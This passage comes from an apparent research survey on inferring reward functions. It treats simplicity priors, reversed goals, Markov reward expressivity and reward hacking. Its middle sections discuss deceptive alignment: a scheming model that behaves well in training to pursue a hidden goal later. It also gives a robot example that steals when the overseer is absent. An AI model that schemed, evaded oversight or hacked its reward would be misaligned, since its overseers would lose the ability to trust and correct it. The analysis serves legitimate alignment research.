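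They conclude that the learner needs assumptions that nobody could derive from observation alone. These "normative assumptions" are beliefs about which reward functions are likely, or about what counts as nearly rational behaviour. People must share some of them, because they often agree about what someone else wants and where that person goes wrong.

### Could the sensible explanation still be the shortest?

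Critics have pointed out that the proof leaves open whether the shortest explanation is the sensible one. If it is, a search in order of length will find it before the three degenerate pairs, because their programs begin with the shortest explanation and add something to it. This holds even if the sensible explanation is extremely long, since only its length relative to the alternatives matters.

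The same critics draw a parallel with physics, where a theory combines laws with initial conditions. One could also explain the history of the universe with empty initial conditions and a law that lists every event, but nobody concludes from this that Occam's razor is useless in physics.

Armstrong has replied that physicists mainly want predictions, and a learner that knows π already has those. Splitting π into a planner and a reward function is a further step. The sensible pair also contains information about how far the person falls short of optimal behaviour in every situation. Unless a short program can compute this information from π, the pair must be longer than π. The critics answer that this assumes what it should prove, because if the shortest program for human behaviour already combines wants with flawed planning, the information about mistakes adds almost no length.

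The disagreement is therefore partly about how human minds work. The shortest description of a brain seems unlikely to divide neatly into one reward function and one planner, and if it doesn't, someone has to decide which parts count as wants. The critics' reply also shows that two explanations can be "about as simple" and still have very different weights under a prior that halves the weight with every extra bit. If c is 20 bits, the shortest explanation can have about a million times the weight of a degenerate one.

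Speech is also behaviour, so a learner can explain what people say without treating it as sincere. Someone who says they ought to be exercising instead of watching television seems to be reporting a mistake, but a greedy planner with a reward for saying those exact words would say the same thing. A learner that treats the remark as sincere makes a normative assumption, though a mild one.

### A goal and its reversal

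The most general of these arguments does not depend on whether the sensible explanation is the shortest. Take the shortest program for a reward function R and add the instruction "multiply the result by −1". The new program computes −R, so

K(−R) ≤ K(R) + c

where c is the length of the added instruction. The weight of −R is therefore at least 2^(−c) times the weight of R. The same reasoning with the roles exchanged gives K(R) ≤ K(−R) + c, so the reversed function could even be the shorter of the two. An upper limit on K could separate them only if it happened to fall in the narrow gap between their complexities. Human welfare is presumably very complicated to specify, but a prior that gives it an appreciable weight gives nearly the same weight to its opposite.

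For any computable change T to a reward function, such as multiplying by −1, K(T(R)) is at most K(R) plus the length of a program for T, plus a small constant. For example, a goal that matches the intended one until a certain date and reverses afterwards needs only enough extra bits to specify the date and the switch.

Data can still separate R from −R. Suppose a person compares two runs, and R scores one of them higher by 1. If the person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, they choose that run about 73% of the time under R and about 27% of the time under −R. Each comparison then provides on average about 0.67 bits of evidence for the correct sign. Even if R started with a disadvantage of 20 bits, about 30 comparisons would usually make up for it.

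That calculation assumes a fixed behavioural model. If the planner is also unknown, the reversed planner explains every choice equally well, and no number of comparisons helps. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet with a strong hand. She may want the money and expect to win because her cards are strong. Or she may be attracted to her opponent, Bob, want him to have the money, and expect to lose because he seems confident. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but she calls in either case. One might tell the two cases apart by examining the algorithm she uses, but only by assuming that the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really represents that.

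Training usually provides the fixed interpretation for a trained system's acquired goal. A skilled CoinRun agent that avoided the coin would earn no reward, and training would change it. A system keeps a bad goal through training only if it behaves well anyway, either because the bad goal and the intended one lead to the same behavior on the training levels or because the system has some other reason to behave well.

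### What "simple" means for a neural network

The argument about K concerns a search through programs in order of length, so it does not automatically apply to neural networks. Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, tested a small network that turns seven yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible inputs, so the network might compute any of 2¹²⁸ functions. They drew the weights at random many times and recorded which function resulted. Some functions turned up vastly more often than others, and the frequent ones were simple, meaning that their lists of 128 outputs contained many repeated patterns and compressed well.

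Trained networks may favor different functions from networks with random weights, so *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (Mingard et al., 2021) compared two ways of finding a function that fits the training data. The first was gradient descent, the usual training procedure, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error. The second was to draw random weights repeatedly and keep only the draws that fit the data. The two methods had similar probabilities of producing a given function, which suggests that much of the bias is present before training starts.

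Later work shows that the simplicity bias depends on the network's design. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard and colleagues varied the strength of the bias by changing how widely the initial weights vary. The number of possible functions roughly doubles with each additional bit of complexity, and they found that the bias in successful networks cancels this growth. Networks with a weaker bias generalised worse on structured data. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney and colleagues replaced the standard function each unit applies to its input with one learned for the task. The best replacements for images were nearly identical to the standard ones. A weaker simplicity bias worked better on some other tasks, including ones where networks are prone to relying on a simple but misleading cue.

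These studies measure simplicity by how well outputs compress or by how often random weights produce a function. Belrose and Pope's safety argument uses a third measure, how slowly the output varies with the input. The measures can give different results. A program that reports whether a binary string contains an odd number of ones is very short, but its answer flips whenever any single digit changes, so by the third measure it is as complex as a function can be. "Behave well until a certain signal appears" is also a short instruction that produces an abrupt change in behavior.

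However, a reversed reward function is exactly as likely as the original under the common assumption that the network computes reward as a weighted sum in its last layer. Multiplying that layer's weights by −1 multiplies the reward by −1, and engineers normally draw the initial weights from a distribution symmetric around zero. Random weights therefore produce R and −R equally often, so c is in effect zero and only the training data can favour one over the other.

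### Counting deceptive goals

Training data cannot rule out a bad goal if a system with that goal deliberately behaves as the training process rewards. Researchers call this deceptive alignment, or scheming. The system expects that behaving well in training will help it pursue some other aim later. By assumption, it behaves the same way in training as an aligned system, so which of the two emerges depends on inductive bias.

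Evan Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) compares three kinds of system, all of which fully understand what their trainers want. The first contains the intended goal itself. The second contains a pointer to it, such as "whatever these instructions ask for". The third has a different long-term goal and cooperates for the time being. Hubinger imagines each system as having three parts: a model of the world, a general procedure for finding good plans, and a goal. All three systems need the same first two parts, so any difference in length comes from the goal.

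The system with the intended goal must contain a full description of that goal. A pointer to the goal is shorter but easy to get slightly wrong, and Hubinger compares a system that uses one to a duckling that treats the first thing it sees as its mother. The deceptive system can have any long-term goal, including one with a very short description, like "gold coins". Hubinger concludes that once the intended goal is complicated enough, the deceptive system is the simplest of the three, and that there are far more systems of this kind.

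Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) contains a similar argument. Schemers can earn high reward with almost any goal that extends far enough into the future, while other systems need fairly specific goals, so in this sense there are "more" schemers. Carlsmith prefers to argue more loosely that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, and that the possibility therefore deserves substantial weight.

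Counting the memory settings that produce each goal gives the same result as a simplicity prior. Suppose a system stores its goal in N bits of memory and a particular goal requires k of them to have specific values. The other N − k bits can have any values, so 2^(N−k) of the 2^N possible settings produce that goal, a share of 2^(−k). Weighting every goal equally would not give this result.

Carlsmith estimates that the saving in complexity is tiny. Suppose the system's model of the world contains 2⁵⁰ concepts, or about a million billion. A 50-bit code can then pick out any one of them, including the trainers' intended goal, which the system is assumed to understand already. Even if the deceptive system's goal took no bits to specify, the saving would be at most 50 bits. A network with a trillion weights of 16 bits each stores 16 trillion bits, so the saving is about three trillionths of the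 total.

This estimate undermines Hubinger's claim that more complex aligned goals take more bits to encode, because the full description is already in the world model and the goal only has to refer to it. Although 50 bits is a small share of the total, it favours deception by a factor of about a million billion under a prior that halves the weight with every bit. The difference matters little only if training is less sensitive to simplicity than this prior, or if deception has disadvantages of its own. Fifty bits is about six characters of ordinary text, so almost any additional machinery for planning the deception would cancel this advantage. Hubinger maintains that no such machinery is necessary, since the general planning procedure can work out that cooperating serves the model's goal. Carlsmith is less sure that this reasoning requires nothing extra.

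Hubinger also measures the problem in bits. If training favours deception by 10 bits, he thinks fairly modest changes to the training process might be enough, while a gap of 10,000 bits could require a fundamentally different process. He doesn't claim to know which is closer to the truth.

### Belrose and Pope's parody, and the answers to it

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) applies the same form of argument to a case where its conclusion is plainly false. A network is trained to add pairs of four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of tables that assign a sum to every problem has more than 430 million digits. The number of tables that also get all 992 examples right still has more than 430 million digits, and almost all of these tables are wrong about nearly every other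 problem. The counting argument therefore implies that the network should memorise its examples and fail on new ones, but in practice such networks do learn to add.

Networks that generalize badly do exist. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who produced such networks by rewarding them for failing on examples outside the training set. These networks fit the training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new examples. Ordinary training reached 98.5% accuracy on new examples, even though many of the bad solutions lay close to the one it found.

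They blame the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give every outcome equal probability when there is no reason to favour any. Its results depend on how one divides up the outcomes, and the idea of a goal doesn't determine which division is correct. If the possible goals are "be helpful", "make paperclips" and "collect stamps", two thirds of them are bad. If they are "be helpful" and "anything else", half are bad. Listing red and blue paperclips separately would raise the share again.

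Hubinger objected that the parody counts functions, when it should count programs or settings of the network's weights. Many more settings produce simple functions than produce random tables, so counting settings correctly predicts that networks generalise. Experiments by Valle-Pérez and Mingard support this reply. However, the reply also removes the support for the original claim that schemers must be more numerous. Defending that claim would require estimating how many settings of a large network's weights produce a schemer and how many produce an aligned system, which nobody knows how to do.

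In a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, Carlsmith replies that people can hardly do without something like indifference. If we know only that one of a thousand townspeople is a murderer, it would be odd to be confident that it is a particular one of them. That is fair, but there is no natural list of possible goals as there is of a town's residents. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) includes the condition "absent any strong reason" in its general form of the argument. Most of the disagreement is about whether the known biases of neural networks amount to such a reason.

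Belrose and Pope also reject the argument that schemers are likely because they are simple. If "simple" means "short in a language that gives likely hypotheses short codes", then calling schemers simple only restates that they are likely. If it means something else, the argument needs evidence that training favours simplicity in that sense. Belrose wrote in a reply to readers that by simplicity she does not mean the prior based on program length. She and Pope suggest that the literature on scheming takes its idea of schemers from Paul Christiano's speculations about harmful agents inside that prior, and that real networks look nothing like it.

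Belrose and Pope's own evidence is also limited, because good performance on new addition problems only shows how a network handles fresh examples of the same kind. A schemer would do well on those too, since it would have the same reason to cooperate. The success of deep learning therefore weakens the case for predicting by counting, but it does not directly show that schemers are rare. Belrose and Pope give other reasons to doubt that schemers are likely, including their argument about slow variation. They also question an assumption behind both Hubinger's comparison and the simplest counting arguments, that networks will have a separate place for a goal which could be filled with any goal. On their view, a goal is a convenient way to describe a pattern of behaviour, so one cannot choose a goal at random and then derive the behaviour from it.

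| Argument | What it counts or weighs | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's strict count | Goals, each weighted equally | A reason to prefer one list of goals |
| Hubinger's simplicity argument | Bits needed to specify the goal, given a world model | Evidence that training halves the odds with each such bit |
| The addition parody | Complete tables of answers, each weighted equally | Nothing more, since it only has to show that such counts can fail |
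| The corrected count | Settings of the network's weights | An estimate of the share that produces schemers |
| Slow variation | How abruptly outputs change with inputs | A way to apply this to something like betrayal |

All of these arguments compare finished systems, which makes sense only if training tends to produce the same kind of system by any route. Hubinger leans slightly towards that view but also considers the alternative, that the outcome depends on the order of events. There is some evidence for the alternative, since copies of one language model given the same further training sometimes generalised quite differently. A system might first acquire a crude goal, such as a liking for things that look like gold coins, and later come to understand its training. A small change that made the crude goal long-term would then lead the system to cooperate fully, and training would no longer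 push it to change the goal. Whether this happens depends crucially on how much each step improves performance in training, and Hubinger's estimates of that are also informal.

Estimates of the likelihood of deception understandably vary widely. Hubinger considers it the default outcome, and Carlsmith puts the probability at about 25% for suitably advanced, goal-directed systems trained with ordinary methods. David Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, puts it below 1%, and Belrose and Pope suggest 0.1% or less.

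### Penalising slow computation

A deceptive system has to work out that cooperation serves its real aim before it can start on the task. An aligned system can skip that step. This has led to interest in speed priors, which penalise computing time as well as length. Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the term in 2002. Whether such a prior would discourage deception depends on how it combines the two costs, and Armstrong and Mindermann give two versions. In simplified form, for a program of length l that runs for t steps, they are

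l + log₂ t  and  l + t.

Suppose deception lengthens a computation of a billion steps by 10%. If the penalty is the logarithm of the running time, deception adds log₂ 1.1, or about 0.14 bits. A goal that is 50 bits shorter would outweigh that increase unless deception made the computation 2⁵⁰ times longer. Without the logarithm, deception adds 100 million to the penalty, and an aligned system wins even if the deceptive one has a much shorter description.

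The version with a large penalty would probably also be a poor guide to the world. Looking up memorised answers in a table is very fast, so a large enough penalty on running time favours the table over a short program that calculates the answers. Hubinger thinks speed priors are uncompetitive for this sort of reason. He cites an experiment in which language models of different sizes learned to translate, and the smallest models that could fit the training data almost perfectly did worst on new text. This is only indirect evidence about speed, because a smaller model has less room to store information as well as less computation.

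Standard networks are not strongly biased toward fast computation. A network with a fixed number of layers does about the same amount of computation on every input, so it gains no advantage by stopping early. Its size limits how much computation it can do, but deceptive reasoning that fits within that limit takes no extra time.

Models that write out their reasoning before answering can vary how much computation they use from task to task, and developers could penalise long reasoning. Hubinger suggests that this penalty might remove deception on easy inputs, where planning a deception would take longer than giving the answer. On inputs that require long reasoning anyway, he expects that deception could still be the easiest way to produce the behaviour that training rewards.

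Speed priors do not solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem either. The indifferent planner does not use its reward function, so its planner-reward pair takes hardly any longer to run than the policy π itself. The greedy pair would be slower if it had to check every action against the policy, but a planner that can read the reward function's program can find the copy of π inside it and run that copy once.

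## Leaving undesired rewards out of the set a learner can represent

A simplicity prior gives every computable reward function some weight, but a learner with a restricted hypothesis class cannot return a reward function outside that class, whatever the data. The restriction applies only to the learned reward function, so an agent trained on that function can still acquire a goal outside the class. The difficulty is finding a class that excludes the bad goals and includes the intended one.

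### How designers narrow a class

One common method is to choose a few features φ₁, …, φₙ, which are numbers that a program computes from each transition, and to allow only weighted sums of them:

R(s, a, s′) = w₁·φ₁(s, a, s′) + … + wₙ·φₙ(s, a, s′).

If a learner can only represent rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features, the choice of features limits which goals it can acquire. With only the features "touches the coin" and "dies" in CoinRun, no choice of weights gives a reward for going right. A policy's score is the same weighted sum of its feature totals, where each total is the expected discounted amount of that feature over a run. Two policies with equal totals therefore get equal scores whatever the weights.

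If the weights are unrestricted, the class contains −R whenever it contains R. A designer who knows whether each feature should raise or lower the reward can exclude the reversed goal, −R, by fixing the signs of the weights. A simplicity prior could not exclude it.

Another method is to shorten the horizon. At γ = 0 an agent considers only the next reward, so in the example with "left" and "right" the original reward function makes it go left. But the shaped function gives a reward of 9 for entering M, which makes the same agent go right. For any long-term plan, a reward function that gives 1 for each action in the plan and 0 for any other action makes this agent carry out the whole plan. A short horizon therefore excludes long-term plans only if the class contains no reward function that encodes their steps.

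The third restriction is that reward depends only on the current transition, not on what happened earlier. This is already part of the definition of a reward function, and researchers call such reward functions Markov. Most learners have this restriction, and several papers have worked out what it excludes.

### A task that no Markov reward captures

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer who must convey a task to a learning agent through a reward function. A task can be defined as a set of acceptable policies. A reward function expresses such a task if the acceptable policies all score equally well and every other deterministic policy scores worse.

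Their smallest interesting example has two states and two actions, and Alice accepts the two policies that use a different action in each state. For instance, Bob could be a guard who makes a morning round and an evening round and checks gate A or gate B on each. Alice wants him to check both gates every day, in either order. A Markov reward function consists of four numbers here: m_A and m_B for the morning, e_A and e_B for the evening. The scores for one day are

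| Morning gate, evening gate | Score | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | m_A + γ·e_B | Yes |
| B, A | m_B + γ·e_A | Yes |
| A, A | m_A + γ·e_A | No |
| B, B | m_B + γ·e_B | No |

The scores of the two acceptable policies add up to the same number as the scores of the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies therefore cannot both score higher than both unacceptable ones, whatever the four numbers are. Later days only multiply all four scores by the same factor.

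The task that cannot be expressed here is a useful one. By the same equation, however, no Markov reward expresses the opposite task, "check only one gate all day, whichever it is". A burglar would care about a particular gate, and "always check gate A" is easy to express with a reward of 1 for each check of A. For any deterministic policy, some Markov reward makes it optimal by rewarding each of its actions, as in the example of the long-term plan. The restriction to Markov rewards therefore still allows any single harmful course of action. It excludes certain tasks that treat several different courses of action as equally good, such as "always move in the same direction" on a grid.

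Abel and colleagues also describe a task that fails for another reason. Alice cares what Bob would do in a state he never reaches, but his behaviour there doesn't affect his score, so no reward function can express what she wants. A safety engineer might well care about such behaviour, for example in an emergency that never arises in training.

Abel and colleagues tested small environments, most with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting some of the sets were inexpressible, and the share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give an algorithm that decides in polynomial time whether a task is expressible in a known, finite environment. A designer could use it to confirm that a particular harmful task is inexpressible, but the result might not carry over to another environment. For example,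 if the guard's evening state included a record of the morning's check, Alice could reward him for checking the other gate. Extra memory would also make harmful tasks of the same form expressible.

### What happens to caution

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, use a stricter standard, counting a task as expressed only if the reward function ranks all policies correctly. They do so because training rarely finds the best policy, so the ranking of imperfect policies also matters. A safety engineer would want many of the tasks that fail this test.

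Suppose a taxi company wants as many trips as possible, provided that the expected safety score is at least 0.

| Policy | Trips | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 3 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 2 |
| Coin toss between A and C | 0.5 | 1 |
| Coin toss between B and C | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The company prefers A to B because B breaks the rule. Both coin tosses satisfy the rule, so between them the company prefers the one with B. No single reward function reproduces these preferences, because the score of a coin toss is the average of its two policies' scores. If A scores higher than B, the coin toss with A must also score higher than the one with B.

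Skalse and Abate prove that if a single reward function can reproduce a ranking of policies based on several separate rewards, then some weighted sum of those rewards can too. A weighted sum trades rewards off at a fixed rate, so a large enough gain in one reward can make up for any loss in another, including safety. Apart from degenerate cases, a single reward function therefore cannot express hard constraints, strict priority for safety, or a rule that judges each policy by its lowest score.

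In practice the loss may be smaller than it sounds. If the agent chooses among finitely many policies, a large enough weight on safety has the same effect as strict priority, because no policy can make enough trips to make up for even the smallest possible reduction in safety. But to choose that weight, the designer has to know how small that reduction can be, and Skalse and Abate leave open how much regret such approximations can cause.

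Markov reward functions also cannot express attitudes to risk. Someone might prefer a certain reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists often model this caution by applying a concave function, such as the square root, to the total. For someone starting with nothing, the certain 5 is worth √5, or about 2.24, and the gamble is worth about 1.66. For someone who already has 100, the gamble is slightly better, at 10.27 against 10.25. The right choice therefore depends on past rewards, but a Markov reward function cannot take them into account unless the state records them. Skalse and Abate show that if γ is at least 0.5 and two Markov reward functions rank all conceivable runs in the same order, their totals differ only by a positive factor and a constant. No rescaling of the rewards can then turn indifference to risk into caution.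 It may be possible in one particular environment, but the designer would need to know that environment in detail.

Finally, some tasks concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. "Always be able to return to the start" is an example, and many proposals for avoiding side effects are tasks of this kind. In any one environment, an ordinary reward function can express such a task by listing the states from which return is possible. No single reward function can express it in all environments, unless the task does not really depend on what is possible.

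The restriction also rules out bad goals of these kinds. The result about risk excludes a preference for long shots as well as caution, and "always be able to prevent your own shutdown" cannot be represented for the same reason as "always be able to return", although an agent might still keep that option open as a means to something else. But a reward of 1 for every paperclip, with no constraints and no aversion to risk, is a valid Markov reward, so on balance the restriction limits careful goals more than single-minded ones.

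### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) identify five conditions that determine exactly which preferences satisfy it. These preferences are between prospects, which are probability distributions over histories. The first four conditions are John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's axioms of rational choice.

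| Condition | In plain words | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent | Declining to compare justice with mercy |
| Transitivity | Preferences do not run in a circle | Apple over banana, banana over chocolate, chocolate over apple |
| Independence | Mixing both prospects with the same third one leaves the preference unchanged | The taxi company's safety rule |
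| Continuity | Some gamble between the best and the worst of three prospects is exactly as good as the middle one | Strict priority for safety |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same event before both prospects multiplies the strength of the preference by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on the event | Alice's wish about the gates |

Alice's wish breaks the last condition because checking gate A makes her prefer B next, and checking gate B makes her prefer A. A single check reverses her preference, which no factor between 0 and 1 can do.

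The preferences meet all five conditions exactly when there are a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) for every event t such that the value u of a history satisfies

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h)

where h is the rest of the history. The discount can vary from event to event, which makes this class somewhat wider than the usual one. With only the first four conditions a reward function still exists, but it may depend on the entire history, since the reward for each event is simply the change in u.

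None of the five conditions concerns harm. If a preference satisfies all of them, so does its exact reversal, with −r in place of r. The fifth condition excludes keeping a promise or taking revenge when the agent has no record of the promise or the wrong. A great many terrible goals meet the conditions that Bowling and colleagues give for a reward function to express a goal.

### Which kinds of preference a learner can pick out

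A wider class of rewards can represent the cautious tasks again. Miura shows in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) that rewards with several components can characterise any set of deterministic policies. Alice could then score checks of gate A and checks of gate B separately and require a minimum of each. But the wider class can also represent every harmful set of deterministic policies. Learning with a wider class may also require much more data.

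Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, use the VC dimension to measure how hard a decision theory is to falsify. They consider choices between two bets whose payoffs depend on which of n states the world is in. In their motivating example, a theorist designs a questionnaire to test a theory, and a journal editor suspects that no possible answers could have refuted the theory. The VC dimension is the length of the longest questionnaire for which the editor would be right.

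| Theory of choice | How the agent values a bet | VC dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Average payoff under one probability distribution | Grows linearly with n |
| Choquet expected utility | Average payoff with a separate weight for every set of states | Grows exponentially with n |
| Max–min expected utility | Lowest average payoff under any distribution in some set | Infinite for n ≥ 3 |

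With 10 states, 11 choices are enough to make it possible to refute expected utility. Making it possible to refute the Choquet theory takes more than 250 choices with 10 states and more than 180,000 with 20. These figures assume that people are neutral about risk, and all three would be higher if the learner also had to infer attitudes to risk.

The infinite value can be explained geometrically. With three states, the possible probability distributions form a triangle, and the agent's set of distributions can be a disc inside it. For any k, there are k bets whose lowest averages over the disc occur at k different points on its edge. Cutting a small sliver off the disc at one of these points raises the value of one bet without changing the others. If the questionnaire offers each bet against a sure payment between the bet's values with and without the cut, then choosing which slivers to cut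 can produce any combination of answers. With two states, the set is an interval, which has only two ends to move, and the theory is learnable.

Expected utility needs little data, but it also leaves out some cautious preferences. Max–min agents guard against the worst of the probabilities they consider possible, and the theory accounts for people who prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown ones, which expected utility cannot do. The class of max–min preferences has infinite VC dimension, but this doesn't exclude them, since an algorithm may still return one.

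Narrower theories can allow for some caution and still be learnable. Nunez and Schneider (2024), in *On the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension and Learnability of the Hurwicz Decision Criterion*, show that preferences that weigh each bet's best payoff against its worst are PAC learnable. This class includes both complete pessimists and complete optimists. Restricting the model also makes preferences about time easier to learn. According to *Learning Time Dependent Choice* (2018), the VC dimension of general discounted preferences over T periods is between T − 1 and T + 1, and it falls to about log(T − 1) for more specific models of discounting.

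### A restriction in the wrong place

Infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory of ideal agents by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, also relies on worst cases. The agent considers a set of probability assignments and minimises its expected loss under the worst of them. Its loss depends on which computations the universe runs, and the theory treats a person's experiences as computations.

In the original version, the loss could never increase when the universe ran more computations, a rule called the monotonicity principle. It allows an agent to want a happy experience or torture to occur, but not to want torture to be absent. An empty universe has to be the worst possible outcome, and adding a separate world full of misery can never increase the loss.

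The principle comes from the theory's method for inferring which computations are running. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* explains that the original method never rules out that every computation is running. For an agent that disliked extra computations, this would be the worst case whatever it did, so the dislike could never give it a reason to choose one action over another.

Unlike the Markov restriction, monotonicity can exclude some goals while allowing their reversals, but it allows the sadist's goal and excludes the compassionate one. Kosoy has called monotonicity's apparent conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory. A related assumption is that the same experience occurring twice counts no more than once, and *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity* describes this assumption as integral to the theory. An agent that follows it cannot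 care how many identical copies of a person suffer.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the restriction by changing the inference procedure. Roughly, the new procedure starts from the possibilities with the fewest computations running and adds others only where consistency requires them. Agents can then want some computations not to run. The original restriction was a by-product of the mathematics, and a designer who chooses a formalism for its convenience could easily exclude good goals in the same way without noticing.

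### How an excluded reward returns by proxy

Even a restriction aimed at the right goal can fail. Suppose a designer infers a reward function for a warehouse robot from recordings of an employee who, unknown to the designer, steals when nobody is watching. The reward function that explains the thefts pays +1 for each item taken while the overseer is absent and −1 for each item taken while the overseer is present. As a precaution, the designer has removed the feature "overseer absent", so this function lies outside the class. The feature "lights off" remains, and it agrees with the missing one in 95% of states. Out of 1,000 equally likely opportunities to take an item, the numbers might be

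| | Lights off | Lights on |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer absent | 475 | 25 |
| Overseer present | 25 | 475 |

Under the excluded reward function, an ideal thief takes the 500 items in the top row and scores 500. The permitted function that gives +1 with the lights off and −1 with the lights on leads the robot to take the 500 items in the left-hand column. That choice scores 475 − 25 = 450 under the excluded function, or 90% of the maximum. The robot therefore still commits most of the theft, even though the learner never returned the excluded function.

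Several weak proxies can together match the missing feature more closely than one good proxy. Suppose the class has three such proxies, each right 95% of the time, with independent errors. A permitted function that sums their rewards is positive whenever at least two of them indicate that the overseer is away. This function agrees with the missing feature in about 99.3% of states and achieves about 98.5% of the excluded score.

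However, a feature can agree with "overseer absent" in most states and still be useless to a thief. If the overseer were absent only 5% of the time, a feature that was always 0 would also agree in 95% of states. The correlation can change once the robot acts. A robot that can reach the light switch has a reason to turn the lights off and take items in front of the overseer, which makes the theft easier to detect but doesn't prevent it.

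Removing a feature excludes the behaviour only if the behaviour leaves all the remaining feature totals unchanged. The designer could ensure that here by deleting every feature that involves taking items, but then the class would contain no reward for the robot's legitimate work.

### Why almost any substitute can go wrong

The same gap opens when a narrow class leaves out the intended reward function and the learner returns a permitted substitute. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when optimising a substitute is guaranteed to do no harm. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

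J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Two reward functions are unhackable if no change from one policy to another improves the score under one function and worsens it under the other.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1. A substitute reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher score to cleaning the attic than to cleaning the other two rooms. A substitute reward that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot either always cleans or always skips each room. Ignoring the kitchen can then lose at most 1, which can cancel a gain from the other rooms but not outweigh it.

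This guarantee fails if the robot can act randomly. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, scores 0.5 under both functions. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 under the substitute and 1 under the true function, so the two functions rank these robots in opposite orders.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. The proof is short when policies can toss a coin at the start and remember the result. Suppose that two functions are unhackable and neither is constant. Some policy is best under both, because otherwise the best policies for each would form a hackable pair. For the same reason, some policy is worst under both. Let π_λ follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise.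 As λ rises from 0 to 1, both scores rise linearly from their minimum to their maximum.

Any other policy π matches the first score of π_α for some α and the second score of π_β for some β. If α is less than β, take δ halfway between them. Then π_δ beats π under the first function and loses to it under the second, so the functions are hackable, contrary to the assumption. The same argument works if α is greater than β. Therefore α and β must be equal for every policy, so both functions rank all policies in the same order.

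Policies without memory need a different argument, because mixing two policies' action probabilities in each state is not the same as tossing a coin at the start to choose between them. A policy's score is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. If two scores rank policies differently, a small change to these frequencies can raise one and lower the other. The theorem therefore holds for any set of policies that allows small changes in every direction. The nearly optimal policies and the nearly deterministic policies both form such sets, so restricting attention to either does not avoid the result.

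It follows that if a restricted class contains no function that ranks policies as the intended reward does, every non-constant function in the class is hackable with respect to the intended reward. Leaving out bad rewards therefore cannot by itself make the remaining ones safe to optimise.

The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, so a substitute reward can count as hackable even if optimising it never goes wrong. A single reversal is enough, even if it is tiny or training would never find it. It also counts when the substitute undervalues a very good outcome that the learner is unlikely to reach, such as a dish-washing robot finding a solution to climate change.

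If a finite set contains policies that do not all behave alike, by contrast, then for any reward function there is another, non-constant one that is unhackable with respect to the first but ranks the policies differently. Gradually changing the original function towards one that reverses some comparison, along a path that avoids constant functions, produces such a function at the point where two policies first tie.

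Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking requires limiting the available policies or the optimisation. They suggest alternatives such as imitating demonstrations, adding constraints, and using quantilizers, which choose at random from the better actions in a trusted distribution instead of taking the best one. In the cleaning example, forbidding the robot to randomise is enough to prevent reward hacking. But the theorem applies again if the agent explores by sometimes acting at random, with probabilities that training can adjust freely in every state.

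## Rewards that need too much data or computation to learn

A learner that can represent a bad goal may still never acquire it, because learning it would take more examples or computing time than anyone supplies. This would protect against bad goals only if they were harder to learn than good ones, but the designer would not have to list them in advance, which a restricted hypothesis class requires.

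### How kernel regression divides up what it learns

Kernel regression is simple enough that theorists can calculate how much data it needs to learn each function. It measures the similarity between a new input x and each training input x′ with a fixed function K(x, x′), called the kernel, and predicts a weighted sum of these similarities. It chooses weights that reproduce the training values, or that come close if the engineer adds a penalty on large weights, called a ridge. Kernel regression also approximates neural networks with extremely wide layers. Each of the network's weights barely changes during training, and the trained network makes nearly the same predictions as kernel regression with a kernel that depends on the architecture.

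An eigenfunction of the kernel, also called a mode, is a function φ for which averaging K(x, x′)·φ(x′) over all inputs x′ gives λ·φ(x), where the number λ is its eigenvalue. Any two modes are orthogonal, meaning their product averages to zero over the inputs. Every target function is a weighted sum of modes.

*The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) defines the learnability of a target function f, scaled so that its square averages 1. Learnability is the average of f(x)·f̂(x) over inputs and training sets, where f̂ is the learner's prediction after training on n values of f. For an eigenfunction, it lies between 0, when the learner has picked up nothing, and 1, when it has learned the function perfectly. Without a ridge penalty, the learnabilities of any complete set of orthogonal functions add up to exactly n.

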